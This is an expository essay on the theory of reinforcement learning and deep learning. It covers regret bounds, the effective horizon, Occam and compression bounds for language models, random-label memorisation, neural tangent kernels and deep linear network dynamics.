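Most reinforcement learning theory starts from a narrower class of environments than AIXI's. In a Markov decision process, the environment is in one of $S$ states, and the agent chooses among $A$ actions. The current state and action alone determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The agent often acts in episodes of $H$ steps. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Regret is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected while learning.

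In the tabular setting the learner keeps separate estimates for every combination of state and action. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an algorithm that adds a bonus to actions with uncertain results, which makes it try them. After enough steps $T$, its regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{HSAT},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. No algorithm can do essentially better on every environment of that size. With 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 5 steps, the formula gives a regret of 10,000 after a million steps. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, that is 0.01 per step.

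An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, so it can have up to $2^{1024}$ states, about $10^{308}$. When rewards are at most 1, regret cannot exceed $T$, and the bound only drops below $T$ once $T$ is larger than $HSA$. For the console this takes more than $10^{308}$ steps, so the bound rules nothing out for any training run that could ever take place. Yet deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks in place of the table, plays many Atari games well after millions of steps.

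The theorem is correct, but it covers environments in which one state reveals nothing about any other. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, a player who has learned to avoid cars in one lane can avoid them in the next.

### When a few features replace the states

A linear Markov decision process describes each state and action by a list of $d$ known features, $\phi(s,a)$. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features:

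$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta, \qquad p(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\mu(s').$$

The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. If $V(s')$ is the expected reward from the next state onwards, then

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \phi(s,a)\cdot\Big(\theta + \sum_{s'} \mu(s')V(s')\Big).$$

The bracket is a list of $d$ numbers that doesn't depend on the current state. A learner that estimates these numbers for each step of the episode can compute the Q-value in any state, even one it has never visited. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, 2019) proves a regret bound of about $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ for a polynomial-time algorithm. With 10 features and episodes of 5 steps, this formula gives a regret of 0.01 per step after 1.25 billion steps, whether there are a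 thousand states or $2^{1024}$.

The linearity assumption fails easily. Suppose a door opens only if the agent has a key and stands in front of it, and the features record these two facts separately. A linear function adds their separate effects, but here neither fact is worth anything without the other. We can add a feature for the combination, but if every combination of $n$ such facts matters, we need $2^n$ features. In the extreme case, each state-action pair gets its own feature, so $d = SA$ and the problem is tabular again.

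Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, note that suitable features are not available for the environments practitioners care about. Among more general measures, the eluder dimension, which measures how long the values of functions in a class can stay unpredictable from earlier observations, can be exponentially large even for a shallow ReLU network. The decision-estimation coefficient applies to any sequential decision problem but is intractable to compute in practice.

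### The effective horizon

Deep reinforcement learning also explores in a way that theory shows can be inefficient. DQN trains a network to predict Q-values, and PPO adjusts a network that chooses actions. Both of these common algorithms explore mostly by acting at random. If only one sequence of $H$ actions earns a reward, an agent that acts at random may have to try nearly all $A^H$ sequences.

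In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked what distinguishes the environments where these algorithms work. They collected 155 deterministic environments in a dataset called BRIDGE: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 grid worlds. For each one, a program listed every reachable state, often millions. To make this possible, they limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps.

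In 104 of the 155 environments, the best action was the one with the highest Q-value under random play, meaning the one that would turn out best on average if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm. At each step it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random playouts, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. This takes $H^2A^km$ steps over a whole episode, or $H^2A^h$ where $h = k + \log_A m$. The effective horizon is the smallest $h$ for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

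If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon $h$ is about as long as the episode. If every good action earns a point, the effective horizon is short, even when the agent receives all its points at the end, because random playouts still score higher on average after a good move. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, with three actions, $h$ is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with $10^{25}$ in the worst case. PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

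The table compares several bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed in the environments they solved. The correlations compare rankings, so a correlation of 1 would mean a bound puts the environments in exactly the right order of difficulty. The last column gives the median factor by which a bound differed from PPO's step count. The planning window is an older measure that ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps.

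| Predictor | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Median factor for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion |
| States × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |
| The other deep algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The bound based on the number of states is surprisingly close in size because it uses the true counts for these shortened games, but it barely indicates which games are hard. The effective horizon ranks the games by difficulty about as well as one deep algorithm's results predict the other's.

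The effective horizon is of limited use for forecasting because computing it normally requires the full table of states, and anyone who has that table can solve the environment directly. No such table exists for full-length Atari games, so Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare their simple algorithm with PPO and DQN. Their algorithm beat both in two of seven games and one of the two in three more. The original analysis also left out chance events and generalisation, the ability to use what worked in one state in similar ones.

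A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), dealt with both omissions. It made the BRIDGE environments random by repeating the previous action with a probability of 25% at each step. An agent may then never see the same state twice, so it can't average playouts from one state. The paper's new algorithm, SQIRL, instead trains a neural network on random playouts to estimate Q-values across many states. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, all of which PPO or DQN also solved. PPO solved 96, DQN 76 and the original algorithm 26.

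The number of steps SQIRL provably needs grows exponentially only with the effective horizon, but the proof assumes that the network generalises to new data of the same kind. Laidlaw and colleagues justify this assumption for large networks mainly by experience, because worst-case bounds for supervised learning give it little support.

The effective horizon also doesn't account for the format of an agent's input, because it depends only on the underlying states, actions and rewards. Conserva and colleagues trained DQN on variants of two small grid worlds and two Atari-like games, giving it either images or a list of numbers that fully described the state. The format clearly mattered in these experiments: DQN did better with images in the two larger games and with numbers in the simplest grid world. A linear model using the effective horizon and two other standard measures of difficulty explained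 only 9% of the variation in regret across both formats, compared with about 60% for the lists of numbers alone and 30% for images alone. Four types of environment are too few to support a general conclusion.

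## Why do the guarantees of learning theory say little about large neural networks?

The guarantee for SQIRL assumes that its neural network generalises to new data. Learning theorists try to prove such assumptions with generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new examples from the same source. For large networks, most of these limits are vacuous, meaning too high to be informative, because they are above 100% or above the error of random guessing.

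### The Occam bound

The simplest generalisation bound depends only on the number of training examples and on how many bits it takes to write the model down. Suppose we fix a code for models before we see any data, and a training algorithm then picks a model whose code has $C$ bits. If the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

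where the test error is the expected error on new examples.

The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance, whose training error is an average of $n$ independent results. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the training error falls more than $\varepsilon$ below the test error is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But the algorithm chooses its model after seeing the data, and may choose one whose training error is low by chance. We therefore allow each model with a $C$-bit code a failure probability of only $\delta\,2^{-C}$. If no codeword is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ over all models. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta\,2^{-C}$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

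With a million training examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 23.5 for a network with 100 million 16-bit weights, which takes 1.6 billion bits to describe. This allows a gap of up to 2,350% between training and test error, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 100%. If we could describe the network in 100,000 bits, the bound would be about 0.19, and a training error of 5% would guarantee a test error of at most 24%. The bound drops below 1 only if the description takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

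The bound is named after Occam's razor, but its proof doesn't depend on how simple the model itself is. At most $2^C$ models can have codes of $C$ bits or fewer, and the fewer models there are, the less likely it is that one fits the data by luck. The theorem would still hold if we gave the short codes to the most complicated functions. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the same point about learning theory in general, whose theorems concern the flexibility of a whole class of models. They know of no theorem showing that individually simple models generalise better, and how simple a model looks depends on the language we use to describe it.

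A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points however we label them, but not four, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension need not match the number of parameters, since the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. Bounds based on the VC dimension hold for all models in the class at once, a property known as uniform convergence, and for every possible source of data.

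### Networks that memorise random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) tested how flexible ordinary image classifiers are. It trained the usual networks with the usual settings, but with random labels on all the training images in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The labels had no connection to the pictures, so a network could only get them right by memorising them.

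| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |

Random guessing gets 10% of the test images right. The networks took only a small factor longer to memorise the random labels than to learn the true ones, and they could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

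A bound based on flexibility depends on the network and the number of examples, but not on the labels. When the small Inception network is trained on random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least 90 points. The same bound applies when the network is trained on true labels, although the actual gap is then only 14 points.

Practitioners also use regularisation, meaning measures against overfitting such as a penalty on large weights, but the accuracies in the table come from runs without it. Regularisation therefore cannot explain them by keeping the network in a small part of its class. Adding random crops of the images and a weight penalty raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

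All of this is consistent with the theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a guarantee covering every source of data requires a class of low flexibility, but a flexible class can still do well on the data that occur in practice. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still describes the classical measures as often vacuous for the weights of language models.

### Counting only what training finds

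Theorists responded by trying to count only the networks that gradient descent reaches. Many of the resulting bounds use the size of the weights, or their distance from their starting values, instead of the number of parameters. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each image, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of almost 5 because the weights moved further from their starting values. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

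They then constructed a case in which every bound of this type must fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its label of +1 or −1, and very many noise coordinates. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights then point in the right direction, while its noise weights are the sum of every training example's noise multiplied by that example's label.

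The classifier is right about an example if its output times the label is positive. The signal always contributes 4 to this product. For a training example, the noise adds about 32, because the noise weights contain that example's own noise. For a new example, the noise adds or subtracts a random amount, typically around 1 if there are a thousand times as many noise coordinates as training examples, so the product stays near 4 and the classifier is almost always right.

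If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the product becomes roughly 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. The reversed data set is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound must limit the gap between training and test error for every classifier that training finds, on every likely data set, and any data sets it excludes must be the same for all classifiers. It therefore has to cover a classifier that has almost no test error but gets every example in a likely data set wrong, so it can't be much below 1. Restricting the class further doesn't help, since it already contains only classifiers that training finds and that generalise well.

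Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden neurons, which they trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more data. But when they moved each training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

The proof covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do, and it leaves open whether regularised training would avoid the problem. The result shows that uniform convergence can fail for a network that generalises well, but the two data sets are artificial, so it does not show that uniform convergence fails for networks trained on photographs or text.

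In the linear example, we could set the noise weights to zero to get a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. But the bound would apply to this simplified classifier, not to the one that training produced.

### Compressing language models

To get a compression bound, researchers shrink a network until it can be described in few enough bits for the Occam bound to be useful. The guarantee then covers the smaller network rather than the original.

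For language models, the error is usually a loss in bits per token, $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits. The Occam bound, multiplied by the loss's range, holds for this loss. But the loss is infinite when a model gives the correct token a probability of zero, so researchers mix a little random guessing into every prediction to limit the range.

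Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first bounds for language models that beat random guessing. They counted each document as one example, because the tokens within a document are not independent. With so few examples, ordinary compression was not enough, so they restricted the training of a network of GPT-2's smallest size, with 124 million weights. A random seed generates the starting weights, and training adjusts only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection expands into changes to the weights. The seed, the list and a few settings fully describe the model.

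The compressed model's loss is provably at most 12.12 bits per token, and its measured loss was 10.53. A model trained without the restriction had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text, so the tighter guarantee applies to a model too poor for practical use.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) obtained much tighter bounds in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* by counting tokens instead of documents. Because tokens depend on each other, they instead bounded the expected loss when each next token is drawn again from the source of the text, with every context in the training text held fixed. The differences between the expected and actual losses form a martingale difference sequence, in which each term averages zero given everything before it, so an inequality similar to Hoeffding's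 applies. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use LLaMA2 models that others had already compressed to two bits per weight. The table compares the results, and its last column gives the upper limit on how often the model's most likely token is wrong.

| Model | Unit counted | Bound in bits per token | Random guessing | Bound on wrong top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 size, restricted training | document | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.41% |
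| GPT-2, 124 million weights | token | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.82% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | token | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | token | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.26% |

The largest model, with 70 billion weights, has a worse guarantee than the 7-billion-weight model because its description is ten times as long while the amount of data is the same. At two bits per weight, the square root in the Occam bound is about 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one.

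These bounds don't apply to contexts missing from the data, which include almost every long prompt from a user. They do show that the models learned more than simple word statistics. The best bound for models that predict each token from the last few by counting was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2.

In practice, developers usually increase the data along with the model. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Describing such a model at three bits per weight takes 0.15 bits per training token, whatever the model's size. They also used a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and their bound allows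 the loss on new text to be up to about 2.6 bits higher. The actual gap tends to be tiny when a model sees each text only once.

For the Pythia models, a series with 70 million to 12 billion weights, the bound on the loss improved with size. This comparison leaves out the largest model because compressing it failed. But most of the remaining gap does not shrink if the number of bits per weight is fixed. To show that it should shrink, Finzi and colleagues used the course of training to estimate how much information a model takes in from its data. This amount grew only roughly as the square root of the number of weights. The resulting bounds are looser than the first ones for the models tested, and they keep improving only if the measured scaling law continues to hold. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain why the networks contain so little information. The bounds also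 apply only to predicting single tokens in existing text, not to the quality of what a model writes.

Newer bounds are not always tighter. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2, which is barely better than guessing. With less calibration data, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous.

The tightest results so far cover only the last stage of training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from a finished model with 4 billion weights and improved it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They trained one version with many adjustable numbers, then trained a second version, with very few, to imitate the first, and rounded each of these to one of five values. The second version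 kept 84–97% of the first one's accuracy. On four kinds of task, its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy, but still above the original model's accuracy.

Only the change to the weights counts towards the bound, because the original model was fixed beforehand. For the mathematics tasks, the Occam formula implies a change of about a kilobyte, added to a model of about 8 gigabytes. The bound therefore shows that the change did more than memorise the training tasks, but it does not explain why the original model was so easy to improve. It also assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, and that the original model does not depend on the training tasks. Some of these tasks come from public collections such as the MMLU test, and the second assumption fails if the original model was trained on them. Zhu and colleagues have not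 shown that such small changes are enough for larger models.

### Selection for performance

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by using models small enough for the classical bounds, but they rarely do, because larger networks predict better. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton describes how researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method that makes better use of ever cheaper computing overtakes it. In Go this happened about twenty years later than in chess, through search and learning from self-play. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. In each case, researchers adopted the method that performed best, whether or not anybody could prove much about it.

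Selection of this kind would favour methods that are hard to analyse only if the qualities that help a method improve with scale also made analysis harder. Learning theory gives some support for this. A class of models small enough for a useful bound may contain no model that fits the task well, and the flexibility that lets a network learn from more data also lets it memorise random labels. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that we should build in only the methods that can discover those contents. If he is right, a full account of what a network has learned will be long even if the training rule is simple.

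The best compression bound for a language model, however, fell from 11.95 bits in 2023 to 4.28 in 2024, while the model analyzed grew from 458 million weights to 7 billion. Much of this improvement came from a better way of counting the data, so scale helped the analysis. Sutton's evidence is also selective, because he lists contests that methods with more computation won but no such methods that failed. Convolution, which he names among the few ideas that computer vision kept, is itself built-in knowledge, because it assumes that a feature looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

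### Rahimi's charge of alchemy

Researchers disagree about how much the missing theory matters. Ali Rahimi of Google said in a December 2017 award speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field relied on tricks that worked but that few people understood.

Yann LeCun of Facebook called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and cited the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He compared researchers who use only methods they understand to someone who looks for lost car keys under a streetlight. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from this comparison.

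LeCun's examples show that practice can come before theory, but not that theory always follows. Alchemy also led to useful discoveries, as Windows on Theory notes. A critic quoted by VentureBeat objected that earlier engineering, unlike deep learning, rested on natural science. This is only partly true of the steam engine, which helped motivate thermodynamics. Simon and colleagues use the steam engine and the aeroplane to argue for more theory, because thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines and aerodynamics made better aircraft possible. They also confirm part of Rahimi's complaint, noting that researchers still find most training methods by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

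In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, however, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from, rather than generalisation bounds. He wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help". According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he considered alchemy acceptable for photo-sharing services but not for systems that society depends on. He and several colleagues later proposed removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter. Recht, who shared the award, had already co-written a paper that fits Rahimi's request. This random-label study changed only the labels and ruled out several popular explanations of why networks generalise.

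## What do exactly solvable networks and infinite-size limits explain?

Simple theorems of the kind Rahimi asked for exist for two simplified neural networks. A deep linear network has several layers but no non-linear functions between them. A linearised network keeps those functions but approximates its output as a linear function of the weights. We can calculate the whole course of training for both.

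### Deep linear networks

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, so $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could represent the same functions, but because the weights multiply each other, the loss is not convex, and training proceeds differently than it would with a single matrix.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) calculated this course by splitting the data into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how much of the correlation between inputs and outputs it accounts for. If the input features are uncorrelated and the starting weights are aligned with the modes, each mode develops independently, as if it had a network of its own with one weight per layer. Call these weights $u$ and $v$. Gradient descent with very small steps changes $u$ at the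 rate $v(s-uv)/\tau$ and $v$ at the rate $u(s-uv)/\tau$, where the constant $\tau$ sets the time scale. If $u = v$, their product $a = uv$, the part of the mode learned so far, follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. Growth is proportional to $a$ at first, so a mode that starts near zero hardly changes for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at $s$.

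If two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.01, the strong mode reaches half its final value at $t = (\tau/8)\ln 399 \approx 0.75\tau$, and the weak one at $(\tau/2)\ln 99 \approx 2.3\tau$. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 4% of its final value. A single matrix trained on the same data would learn half of each mode by about $0.69\tau$, so the difference in timing comes from the extra layer.

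*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used the solution to explain why children usually learn broad categories before finer ones. Suppose a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each of the four also has one property of its own, such as flying. The mode that separates animals from plants is then $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ times as strong as the one that separates the canary from the salmon, so the network learns it first. An earlier non-linear network, trained on a larger set of living things, had also learned to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then individual items.

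Random starting weights are not aligned with the modes, so the exact solution rarely applies directly. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* explains that it is still a good approximation when the weights start small, because the network quickly aligns with the modes before learning them. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes this learning phase as a series of plateaus. At each plateau, the slope is almost zero, although the loss can still fall in some directions. The network stays there for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale, then learns the next mode comparatively fast.

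The order also depends on the optimiser. In a six-layer linear network, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found the same stages when each step used only part of the data, though the modes took longer to learn. But *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of the Muon optimiser, increases all modes at the same rate. If two modes have strengths of 4 and 1, the weak one is fully learned when the strong one has reached a quarter of its final value. According to Simon and colleagues, Muon is among the optimisers that consistently outperform plain stochastic gradient descent on large language models, so we can't assume that those models learn their strongest patterns first.

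The main limitation is that the trained network can only compute a linear function of its input. Like a linear Markov decision process, it can't handle the door-and-key example. The modes also develop independently, so learning one never makes another easier to learn.

### The neural tangent kernel

A linearised network can compute non-linear functions of its input. It uses the slopes of the output at the starting weights $\theta_0$ to approximate the effect of changing them:

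$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Suppose training takes a small step to reduce the error on an example $x'$. The step changes the weights in proportion to $\nabla_\theta f(x')$, and this changes the output for another input $x$ in proportion to

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

This function, the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity of two inputs by how much correcting the network's output on one shifts its output on the other.

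Let $u$ be the list of outputs on the training examples, $y$ the list of right answers and $H$ the table of kernel values for every pair of examples. With squared error and very small steps, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, derive

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -H(u-y).$$

The equation holds for any network, but $H$ normally changes during training. In a linearised network $H$ is constant, so the equation is linear and we can solve it. At the end of training, the prediction for a new input is

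$$f(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + k(x)\,H^{-1}(y-u_0),$$

where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training example, and $u_0$ is the list of outputs before training. This is kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to known examples. Its loss is convex, so training reaches a perfect fit whenever $H$ has an inverse.

We can try this on the neuron $f(x) = a\tanh(wx)$ from the beginning, starting at $a = w = 1$ with the single training point $x = 1$, $y = 1.52$. The neuron initially outputs 0.76 at this point, which is 0.76 too low. The kernel is 0.756 between $x = 1$ and itself, and 0.794 between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The linearised neuron therefore raises its output at $x = 2$ by $0.76 \times 0.794/0.756 \approx 0.80$, from 0.96 to 1.76. The real neuron ends slightly lower, at 1.72, because $a$ grows from 1 to 1.73 during training, which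 changes the kernel.

### How output scaling decides between lazy and rich training

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that the approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. As the hidden layers widen, the kernel at the start of training depends less and less on the random weights, and in the limit it stays constant during training. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the non-linear function and the spread of the starting weights.

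A network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons shows why. Let the output be the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by $\sqrt{n}$. At the start the contributions have random signs, so they add up to roughly $\sqrt{n}$ and the output is around 1. If training moves every output weight by $\delta$ in the helpful direction, the changes add up, and the output changes by about $n\delta/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}\,\delta$. To change the output by 1, each weight needs to move only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. The slopes barely change over such a short distance, so the linear approximation holds. Researchers call this lazy training, because the internal features stay almost as they were at random initialisation.

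If we divide by $n$ instead, the same movement changes the output by only $\delta$. Each weight then has to move by about 1, which is roughly its starting size, however wide the network is. The features therefore change substantially, which is called rich training. The output starts near zero but can still grow to any size during training.

Both kinds of training also occur in finite networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

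*Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) notes that the standard way of setting up a network leads to the lazy limit, apart from a rescaled learning rate, so the limit is not an artificial special case. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a finished language model is close to linear in the weights. But the limit does not describe how a network acquires its features, because it assumes that they stay fixed.

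The rich limit allows features to change, and learning rates derived from it are useful in practice, but it is much harder to solve. Theorists track the distribution of all neurons instead of following each one individually. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that, for deep networks, the resulting equations describe the learned features only implicitly, through averages that must be consistent with each other.

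Arora and colleagues showed that lazy training also holds approximately at finite width, but their theorem requires layers so wide that it hardly applies to real networks. With three hidden layers and an allowed error of 0.1 in the starting kernel, the formula gives almost two billion neurons per layer, not counting an unspecified constant and a logarithm. This width is sufficient but may be far more than necessary, so only measurements can show how closely ordinary networks follow the kernel.

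### How kernels compared with trained networks

*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) summarises earlier experiments on small data sets, with at most 256 training examples, in which the outputs, accuracy and even individual weights of wide networks stayed close to those of their linearised versions.

Arora and colleagues were the first to calculate the exact kernels of convolutional networks efficiently enough to use all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the collection used in the random-label study. Some of these networks had a pooling layer, which averages each feature over the whole image before the last layer. The table gives test accuracy without extra techniques such as random crops.

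| Layers | Network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The kernels outperformed the networks in four of the ten comparisons, all with six layers or fewer. One of these four results is doubtful, because the three-layer network without pooling never fitted its training data completely. The best network beat the best kernel by about 6 percentage points. Without pooling, the networks gained almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers while the kernels gained nothing, so kernels miss much of the benefit of depth.

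Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, raised the record accuracy for a pure kernel to 91.2% by expanding the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images. The small Inception network in the random-label study reached 89.05%, so a fixed kernel could compete with some trained networks on small images.

Kernel regression needed a lot of computation and memory, however. A standard kernel for the original CIFAR-10 images took less than a minute to compute on one graphics processor, while the kernel of a good convolutional network took around 300 hours. The method also needs a value for every pair of training examples, and for five million images these values took up about 100 terabytes. Kernel regression, whose behaviour we can calculate exactly, therefore became impractical on data sets that neural networks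 handle easily.

Adlam and colleagues also found that the kernels' test loss fell as a power of the number of examples, over four to five orders of magnitude. Large neural networks follow scaling laws of the same form, so a power law alone isn't evidence that a network learns features.

Feature learning matters more as the data grow. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025), the kernel performed about as well as its network on CIFAR-10 with up to about 10,000 examples, but worse with more. On some artificial tasks, the gap appeared at around 1,000 examples. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) found that linearising a network around its trained weights predicts the final result much better than linearising it around its starting weights. This suggests that much of the starting kernel's shortfall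 comes from lacking the features that training creates, although the paper did not investigate further.

### Why networks can need fewer examples

Theorists have proved that feature learning reduces the number of examples needed to learn certain targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. For example, the input might be 1,000 random numbers from a bell curve, and the right answer might be the square of one weighted sum of them. The 1,000 weights in that sum fully specify the target. The kernel of an ordinary fully connected network starts with no preferred direction, so it has to treat the target as an arbitrary quadratic function, with 500,500 coefficients. A network in rich training can turn its neurons towards the relevant direction and then needs to learn only a function of one variable.

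Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that non-linear networks need fewer samples than kernels in such cases. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* lists targets for which the number of examples needed grows as a high power of the input's size, or even exponentially, for kernels, but linearly or as a lower power for networks. These proofs typically assume Gaussian inputs and targets with a known simple structure. They show that a fixed kernel can need far more examples than a network, but not how many more it needs for photographs or text.

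### Tree tensor networks

Deep linear networks are linear in the data and linearised networks are linear in the weights, but ordinary networks are linear in neither. Simon and colleagues list several solvable models that are non-linear in both, including two-layer networks whose neurons square their input, networks that learn modular arithmetic, and simplified attention layers. Each model covers only a special case, and no common theory connects them.

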